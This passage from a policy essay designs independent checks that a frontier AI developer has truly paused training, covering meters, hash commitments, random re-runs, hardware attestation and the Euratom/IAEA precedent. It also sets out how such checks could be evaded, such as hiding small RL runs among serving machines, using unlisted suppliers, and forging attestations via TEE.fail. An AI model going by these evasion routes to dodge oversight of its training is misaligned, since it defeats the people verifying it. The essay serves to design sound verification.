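The other case concerns a customer, the Israeli defense ministry. In May 2025, after reporting by the Associated Press and protests by its employees, Microsoft (2025) said it had reviewed the ministry's use of Azure. It said that it and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents, and had found no evidence that Azure or Microsoft's AI had been used to harm people in Gaza or that the ministry had broken the terms of service.

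In the statement, Microsoft acknowledged that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did in clouds run by other companies. "By definition, our reviews do not cover these situations," it added.

On August 6, the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, had used Azure to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. On August 15, Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling with technical help from a consulting firm.

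By then, senior executives were worried that some staff in Israel had concealed what they knew during the first review, according to Guardian reporting reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Arab News reported that the May finding had relied on assurances from those employees. Some were former members of Unit 8200. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, concluded that the first review had cleared Microsoft partly because the best-informed people were the least forthcoming.

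On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report and had switched off some of the unit's storage and AI services. The evidence included the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. The reviewers had looked only at Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, emails and internal documents, and not at the customer's files. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources "had information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

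Microsoft could see about as much of the customer's activity in May as in September. The storage records were its own, and since the system had reportedly been running since 2022, many of them must have existed during the first review. But in May Microsoft was asking employees whether the ministry had done anything wrong, while in September it was checking its records against a detailed allegation. A provider looking for a hidden training run would do much better with a list of declared jobs to test than with a general request to report anything it had noticed.

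The review also shows that usage records can be useful when nobody can open the files. The records were enough for Microsoft to act, but not to establish what the recordings contained or how the unit had used them. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) lists both among the questions that remain open. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in 2026, says that Covington finished its work without changing the findings. It doesn't mention the departure of the head of Microsoft Israel and several managers, which the Israeli newspaper Globes had reported in May.

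AI has a milder version of the staff problem. A provider's engineers work with a large developer every day, share its technical problems and may hope to work there. They would be the first people anyone asked about a suspicious job. Microsoft's managers in the United States apparently believed the local staff, and a provider's headquarters could easily do the same with the team that looks after OpenAI or Anthropic.

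Microsoft's response to the findings didn't end the conduct. The unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the country within days of the Guardian's report, weeks before Microsoft switched anything off. Another Guardian report, carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, cited intelligence sources who said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Amazon didn't respond to the newspaper. A developer that knew its provider was investigating could move a training run in the same way.

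### Reporting against interest

The nearest precedent for a cloud provider reporting against its own interest is probably Microsoft's announcement in September 2025 that it had cut off services to the Israeli military. In it, Microsoft named a paying customer and contradicted an assurance it had given four months earlier. IHRB thinks this may have been the first time a major US technology company withdrew a product from the Israeli military during the war in Gaza.

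The cost was small compared with what a part-owner would face. Microsoft had no shares in the customer, and it kept most of the ministry's other business, including software licenses and cybersecurity work. The engineering help it gave Israeli military intelligence during the war was worth about $10 million, according to Guardian figures that IHRB cites. A 10% fall in OpenAI's value would cost Microsoft 3,000 times that amount.

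More important, the Guardian had already published its report. In the reporting model, the chance of exposure was therefore close to one, and Microsoft had little to gain by staying silent. It also faced possible legal trouble in Europe, because the servers were in the Netherlands. By September, admitting the problem was arguably the less damaging choice. The case is evidence that a provider will correct itself under outside pressure, although the correction came 50 days after the Guardian's report, which is longer than Anthropic's planned delay. It is weak evidence of what a provider would do if nobody else knew.

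Cloud companies report customers without press coverage when the law requires it, as with images of child sexual abuse. Those customers are usually individuals whose accounts are worth almost nothing. No provider is publicly known to have volunteered damaging information about a developer in which it held a large stake. There may have been no breach to report, or the provider may have dealt with one privately, and outsiders can't tell which.

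Insiders supplied much of the information in both Microsoft cases. Microsoft has since added a way for employees to report concerns about how customers use its technology, anonymously if they wish. These reports go to a team inside Microsoft, which owns 24% of OpenAI. An engineer who saw OpenAI training during a pause could therefore alert Microsoft, but would need another way to reach the relying party.

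## What an independent check would need

An engineer who saw training during a pause would need someone outside both companies to tell, and that person would need enough evidence to act. An independent check would provide both the contact and the evidence. In the scheme described here, the provider still signs an attestation that training has stopped, and an outside checker tests that claim.

### The requirements

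The check has to start from an exact statement of what the developer promised, which might read, "From January 4 to April 3, the developer ran no job on our machines that changed the weights of any model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations." Specifying the dates, machines, models and forbidden work leaves little room for dispute later. The statement also needs to list exceptions. For example, a developer would probably want to keep training the small filters that block dangerous requests, and training an unlisted filter could look like a breach.

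Neither the developer nor the provider should appoint or pay the checker. Otherwise the checker has a reason to be lenient, like the auditors in Gujarat whose pay came from the plants they audited. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. A regulator or trustee could instead pick the checker from a list of qualified firms and pay it a fixed fee from a common fund.

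The companies shouldn't choose the checker's staff or witnesses either. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of its assessors' teams and chooses which employees they can interview. A developer has a legitimate reason to screen people who will see its secrets, but a neutral body could do the screening.

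The checker also needs raw records and meter readings directly from their source, because a developer passing them on could leave out unfavorable ones. To avoid revealing everything at once, the provider could send the checker a hash of the day's complete records each night. If the checker later asked to see a particular day's records, a different hash would show that they had been changed since then. This wouldn't catch records that were false when the provider made them, so the checker would still need some meters of its own.

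Any automatic monitor needs reference data that the checker watched the technicians record, because bad reference data can cause the monitor to accept training. The checker should also test the monitor without warning by running known training, as Kimpson recommends. During a pause, that test would itself break the rule against training unless the checker used its own tiny model and the statement allowed the test.

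The accounts have to cover every provider, because otherwise the developer could train with one they leave out. The checker would receive the signed supplier list and the separate chip-hour reports described earlier.

Random re-checks stop a company from preparing a few spotless examples. The checker should draw the sample only after receiving that day's hashes, so nobody knows in advance which hours it will ask about.

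A checker must be required to report any breach it finds to a named body, such as a regulator, within a few days, even if the breach has already ended. Otherwise the developer might persuade the checker to let it end the breach without a report. The same body could take reports from engineers at the provider and the developer. According to Baker and colleagues, how well that works would depend on how many people know about a breach and how loyal they are.

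Without penalties, a company might accept the risk of being caught. The check raises the chance of exposure, so the penalties can be smaller. But in the earlier model, Amazon would still need to face a $4.9 billion penalty with a 90% chance of exposure. A contract between the companies might not be enough to impose a penalty that large. US courts generally refuse to enforce a contractual payment meant to punish rather than to cover a reasonable estimate of the other side's loss, so a large fine would probably require a law.

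Finally, the checker has to be able to publish its conclusion, including what it could not examine. Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to Reuters reporting carried by Channel NewsAsia. Anthropic's later terms with METR are a reasonable compromise. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted text.

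### A 90-day pause with three providers

Suppose a developer that rents 100,000 accelerators from three providers promises to do no frontier training for 90 days. Provider A owns part of the developer, Provider B sells competing AI, and Provider C is a smaller cloud company.

| Provider | Accelerators | Declared use during the pause | Chip-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50,000 | Answering customers | 108 million |
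| B | 20,000 | Answering customers | 43.2 million |
| B | 10,000 | Safety tests of finished models | 21.6 million |
| C | 20,000 | Switched off | 43.2 million |

Most of the work comes before day 1 and would realistically take at least a month. The checker, the developer and the providers agree on the statement, the alarm thresholds and the deadline for explaining an alarm. The developer waives its confidentiality rights as far as the check requires. The checker installs a power meter at each building and watches several days of ordinary work, including some real training, to record the reference. It then hashes every frontier model the developer holds, including finished models awaiting release. Otherwise, the checker couldn't tell whether a model that appeared in week 8 came from secret training. It also hashes the compressed copies that the developer serves to customers, because their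 hashes differ from those of the originals.

Provider C's machines are the easiest to deal with. Its staff would switch them off while the checker watches, and the checker would seal the racks and leave a meter running. This would account for a fifth of the developer's chip-hours with very little analysis. A recent proposal for an international treaty, which Koopmanschap and Barten treat as technically sufficient, includes the same step for hardware that inspectors can't otherwise verify.

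Each week, the checker compares the providers' chip-hours with the developer's logs. It also reads the weights loaded on a few randomly chosen machines and compares their hashes with the list from before day 1. Then it draws 20 blocks of work at random, each covering 100 accelerators for one hour, and repeats part of each block to see whether the logs describe it correctly. Large models don't always give identical results from the same input, so the repeated outputs may differ slightly from the originals even when the log is accurate. The parties therefore have to agree on a tolerance beforehand.

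Over 13 weekly rounds, that makes 260 checks. Even if the checker repeated every checked block in full, the work would take only 26,000 chip-hours, about 0.01% of the total. The table shows the chance that at least one check would land on a hidden run, assuming the run fills whole blocks and each accelerator performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Hidden run | Chip-hours | Checks spread evenly | Half the checks on test machines, run hidden there | Half the checks on test machines, run hidden elsewhere |
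| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4's estimated size | 14.6 million | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| PaLM's size | 1.8 million | 93% | Over 99.9% | 79% |
| A small RL run | 200,000 | 26% | 70% | 16% |

The test machines need extra checks because safety tests look so much like RL. But if the developer learned that half the checks were going there, it could hide a small training run among the machines that serve customers. The checker should keep the split secret and vary it.

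A checker who inspects a hidden training run may not recognize it. Baker and colleagues list code and data designed to fool a partial re-run as one of the problems researchers still need to solve.

The meters will also raise false alarms. At the error rates in the power simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, the two running buildings would produce about 520 in 90 days if the software judged each five-minute reading separately, but probably none if it combined each day's readings. Bulk testing would add some false alarms.

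Suppose that in week 6 the meter at Provider B shows a steady rhythm for nine hours, and the developer says it was running a large batch of safety tests. The checker asks for the job log, repeats a sample of the tests and confirms that the hash of the weights has not changed. It then closes the alarm and records it for the final report. If the developer refuses to hand over the log, the checker reports the refusal to the named body after the agreed deadline, without waiting for proof of training.

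At the end, the checker takes the hashes again, removes the seals at Provider C and adds up the hours. It can also check the developer's computing payments against the supplier list. A 90-day pause is almost as long as a financial quarter, so if it were timed to match one, the accountants who review the quarterly figures could help look for a supplier missing from the list.

Say that 2 million of the 216 million chip-hours remain unexplained. That is enough for about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly more than the training of PaLM. The checker could then conclude:

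- Provider C's machines did not train anything.
- Almost certainly, no run as large as GPT-4's took place at the three providers.
- The models on the checker's list probably did not change, because every sampled copy matched its original hash.
- A small RL run on an undeclared copy of a model remains possible.

An independent check would not cover machines at a supplier the inspectors didn't know about. It also couldn't rule out preparation for later training. During a pause, a model that answers questions can also write practice problems and worked solutions for its successor to train on, and that work counts as inference.

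If the whole procedure would catch 90% of breaches, a clean report would lower a relying party's estimate of the chance of a breach from 10% to about 1%. If a cheating developer also had a one-in-five chance of using an unlisted supplier, the estimate would fall only to 3%, which is still lower than the 4% to 8% left by a single provider's attestation in the examples at the start.

### Three ways to run the check

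The 90-day example mixes several methods. A relying party with less money or cooperation might have to choose one of three designs.

| Design | Access needed | Cost | Effect on secrecy | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audit of the provider's attestation | Records, staff and samples of jobs | Mostly salaries | The checker sees commercial secrets | Possible now |
| Meters run by outsiders | Power cables, or the network between chips | Low for power meters, much higher for network taps | Power readings reveal little, but network traffic can reveal a great deal | Power meters need trials, and network taps need development |
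| Hardware attestation | The chips' security features, and software that the checker can inspect | Low if existing chips suffice, high if they need new parts | Potentially the best, since the checker may see only a yes or no | Partly available, but not yet dependable against the machine's owner |

An audit would cost far less than renting the machines. If 15 people worked on it for five months at $30,000 each a month, it would cost $2.25 million. Renting the 100,000 accelerators for 90 days, at an assumed $3 an hour each, would cost about $650 million. The audit's weakness is that it relies on people and on records that the provider or developer made. Scher and Thiergart nevertheless emphasize that greater access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. Inspectors can start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, while most of the technical methods in their survey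 need years of research.

Meters take some of this power away from the companies. A power meter can go outside the machine rooms. A network tap, which copies the data passing between chips, could distinguish much more than a power meter. Baker and colleagues think some versions of the tap could fit existing machines, but the strongest would need redesigned hardware next to the chips. Someone would also have to protect the copied data, because a thief might be able to use it to reconstruct parts of the model.

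Outsiders could limit the traffic instead of reading it, which Scher and Thiergart consider one of the more promising approaches. They suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and a very slow one to everything else. Text answers need little capacity. A group producing 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second at four bytes each would send out 0.4 megabytes a second. Training across groups would need far more. A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte at one byte per weight, and groups training together would have to exchange about that much data after every step. Through a link limited to 10 megabytes a second, each exchange would take 28 hours. Even if the developer compressed it a hundredfold, each step would take 17 minutes, compared with about a second in a normal run.

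The limit would also slow RL that ran the model's attempts on one group and adjusted its weights on another. It wouldn't stop training within a single group. In 90 days, 128 chips could perform about 4 × 10²³ operations, less than a sixth of PaLM's total but enough for a small RL run. The limit could also interfere with legitimate work. Some services read prompts and write answers on separate machines and pass large amounts of data between them, so a developer would have to keep both stages inside the same group.

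### What the chips themselves could prove

Hardware attestation relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), the protected area that confidential computing uses. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes how it works. As the machine starts up, the hardware hashes each piece of software it loads, then signs a report of those hashes with a key derived from a secret the manufacturer built into the chip. A checker with the manufacturer's certificate can confirm that the report came from a genuine chip and compare the hashes with those of software it has already approved. The hardware also encrypts data whenever it leaves the processor for ordinary memory, so the data center's operator can't read it.

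To check a pause in training, the checker would approve software that can run a listed model but has no code for changing its weights. Each machine would then send a signed report that it had loaded only that software. These reports could give whoever relies on them strong evidence of what software the machines had loaded, without revealing the model or the customers' questions.

There are several gaps, however:

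- The report shows which software started. If that software has a flaw, or can load further code later, the report may still look perfect.
- A frontier model needs many chips, so the protection has to extend across all of them and the links between them. Support for GPUs is newer and less mature than for ordinary processors.
- A machine that sends no report might be off, broken or training. The checker still needs a complete list of machines.
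- Somebody has to trust the manufacturer. Gloria Z regards the difficulty of auditing the hardware as the biggest problem, because a buyer can't easily confirm that a finished chip matches its published design.

The chip's physical owner may be able to forge hardware attestations. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and other institutions published an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory and extracted the secret keys that sign attestations. They could then present unprotected machines as protected ones, including machines with Nvidia GPUs. Chipmakers generally don't promise protection against someone who can open the server and attach a device to it. Cloud customers may be willing to trust their provider not to do this, but verification of a pause can't rely on that trust, because the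 provider is one of the companies that might cheat.

Commercial demand may close some of these gaps. Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use TEEs to persuade customers that nobody can read their data, so chipmakers have reasons to improve them with or without a pause. Gloria Z suggests building verification on top of these products, so that governments would not have to force companies to install a separate system.

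The more ambitious proposal is flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a system with two parts. A guarantee processor beside the accelerator monitors the accelerator's activity and checks it against an agreed rule. A secure enclosure around both shows whether anyone has tampered with them. The designs would be open source, so rival companies or governments could look for hidden flaws themselves.

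In their preferred version, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor, which might sit in a modified network card, so the checker doesn't have to trust the accelerator's internal workings. The system could, for example, add up the operations that thousands of chips performed on the same job and report only whether the total had passed a limit. The parties could change the rule later only if enough of the stakeholders they had named in advance approved.

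An enclosure that reveals tampering is enough for an attestation about the past. For a promise about the next 90 days, the device would also have to disable the accelerator permanently when someone opened it, because the developer might otherwise break the enclosure in week 2 and accept the consequences. A developer with billions of dollars of chips might understandably worry that the device would disable chips by mistake.

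The main obstacle is time. Petrie and Aarne estimate that if manufacturers built the parts into new accelerators, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of serious work to displace older ones in frontier AI. Adding parts to existing machines would be faster, but attackers might find the parts easier to disconnect. Changing the chips' firmware, the low-level code that runs them, would be faster still but depend on whatever security the chips already have. Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready by 2027, in time for the largest new data centers. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have deployed it at commercial scale.

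They also wanted the system to cost little. They roughly guessed that the extra cost would become a significant burden at 1% to 2% in ordinary circumstances, or at 5% if regulators required the system. If 100,000 accelerators cost $40,000 each, 1% to 2% of the total would be $40 million to $80 million. That is far more than an audit would cost, but the equipment would last for years and could be used to check many pauses.

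For a pause in 2027, a developer would have to rely mainly on an audit, with power meters as a second source of evidence. Hardware attestation could help with machines whose software the checker had approved, if the checker also sealed the servers or watched them with cameras. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programs, including voluntary ones by companies, and hiring people to try to defeat the methods. A short pause that a developer already planned would be a cheap time to run such a pilot.

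### When the relying party is another government

Petrie and Aarne think that trusted intermediaries such as cloud providers might be enough to check computing under a country's own laws. For an agreement between countries, they doubt that any organization would have both every party's trust and such a detailed view of their AI programs. China has little reason to believe Amazon's account of Anthropic, even if Amazon sold all its Anthropic shares. The US would have the same problem with a Chinese provider's account of a Chinese developer.

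According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. In August, IFP recommended that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* compares AI verification with nuclear arms control, where verification made agreements possible between countries that didn't trust each other.

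The most useful nuclear precedent may be Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, because its inspectorate had an obvious stake in the result. Six countries founded it in 1957 to build up their nuclear industries. Under its treaty, it formally owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in civilian use, and its inspectors have access at all times to the places, records and people they need to see. Euratom can punish companies that break the rules, for example by placing them under outside administration for up to four months or, at worst, withdrawing their nuclear materials.

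The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose members included countries from both sides of the Cold War. Euratom's members wanted to keep their own inspectors, but the Soviet Union objected that this would amount to self-inspection.

Euratom, its members without nuclear weapons and the IAEA signed the compromise agreement in 1973, and it took effect in 1977. Euratom kept its inspectorate. The IAEA verifies Euratom's findings and must include independent measurements and observations. It takes account of how effective Euratom's system is, so that it doesn't need to repeat all of Euratom's work. Since 1992 the two have shared more equipment and tasks to save money, but each still draws its own conclusions.

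An arrangement like the one between Euratom and the IAEA would suit cloud providers. The provider would keep the records and do most of the routine monitoring, as Euratom does, and a neutral checker would take its own measurements before accepting the provider's results. The checker would report to a body that both sides belong to, as the IAEA reports to its Board of Governors when it can't confirm that a country is complying. The Board can refer the case to the UN Security Council.

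The comparison has limits. Unlike a cloud provider that has invested in an AI developer, Euratom never owned shares that would fall in value if it reported a violation. Nuclear material also remains in place, so an IAEA inspector who arrives a month later can weigh it and compare the result with the records, whereas computing leaves no material to weigh. The IAEA also has an agreed threshold for how much missing material matters, such as 8 kilograms for plutonium. No comparable threshold exists for reinforcement learning, where a fairly small run might greatly improve a model.

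### What the schemes of 2026 cover

Several schemes for outside assessment of AI developers began or advanced in 2026. They cover the safety of developers' models and practices, so all of them would need to add a check that training has stopped.

METR's work inside Anthropic comes closest to meeting the requirements. METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate, but it chose METR itself. METR's employees have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff, so they could probably examine evidence of whether a training run had stopped. Anthropic would have to add that question to their work and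 agree to let them publish the answer. METR would also need the cloud providers' records to check that Anthropic's internal logs were complete.

OpenAI's program is more limited. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give outside evaluators employee-level access. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than Altman's promise. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but agrees that the program falls short of the commitment.

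Two of the assessors might nevertheless notice if a run that OpenAI had declared stopped was still going. METR will study OpenAI's largest RL run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and Goodfire will analyze models during training. But Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and neither assessor has the job of confirming that no other run exists. Apollo's engagement lasts four months, long enough to cover a 90-day pause, but Mother Jones reported that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect its own security or intellectual property.

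The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more companies but commits them to less. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each agrees to have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether its safety controls work, and to set up an independent board committee to receive the results. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single method. It also creates no legal duty.

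Google signed the accord, but Amazon and Microsoft did not. Google's commitments concern the AI systems it develops and deploys, and nothing in the accord makes it responsible for reporting what OpenAI or Anthropic does on machines rented from Google Cloud.

State legislation has a similar focus. Illinois's SB 315 concerns outside audits of frontier model developers. California's SB 813, in its original 2025 form, would have let the state attorney general approve private organizations to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. Under the 2025 text of California's AB 1405, AI auditors would enroll with a state agency, and members of the public could report auditors' misconduct. That register might help a relying party find a suitable auditor and learn about a bad one, but it wouldn't give the auditor access to a data center.

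None of these schemes appears to impose a duty on a cloud provider as the host of someone else's training. A provider such as Microsoft might be covered by a law for developers because it builds its own models, but an audit of those models wouldn't show whether OpenAI had stopped training on Azure.

OpenAI and Anthropic could meet part of this need without waiting for legislation by amending their cloud contracts. During a declared pause, the contracts would require the provider to give its records to a neutral checker and allow it to report a breach without penalty. The providers already hold the billing and power records this would cover. The same terms would be harder to get from a landlord or leasing company that sees only part of what happens on the machines.
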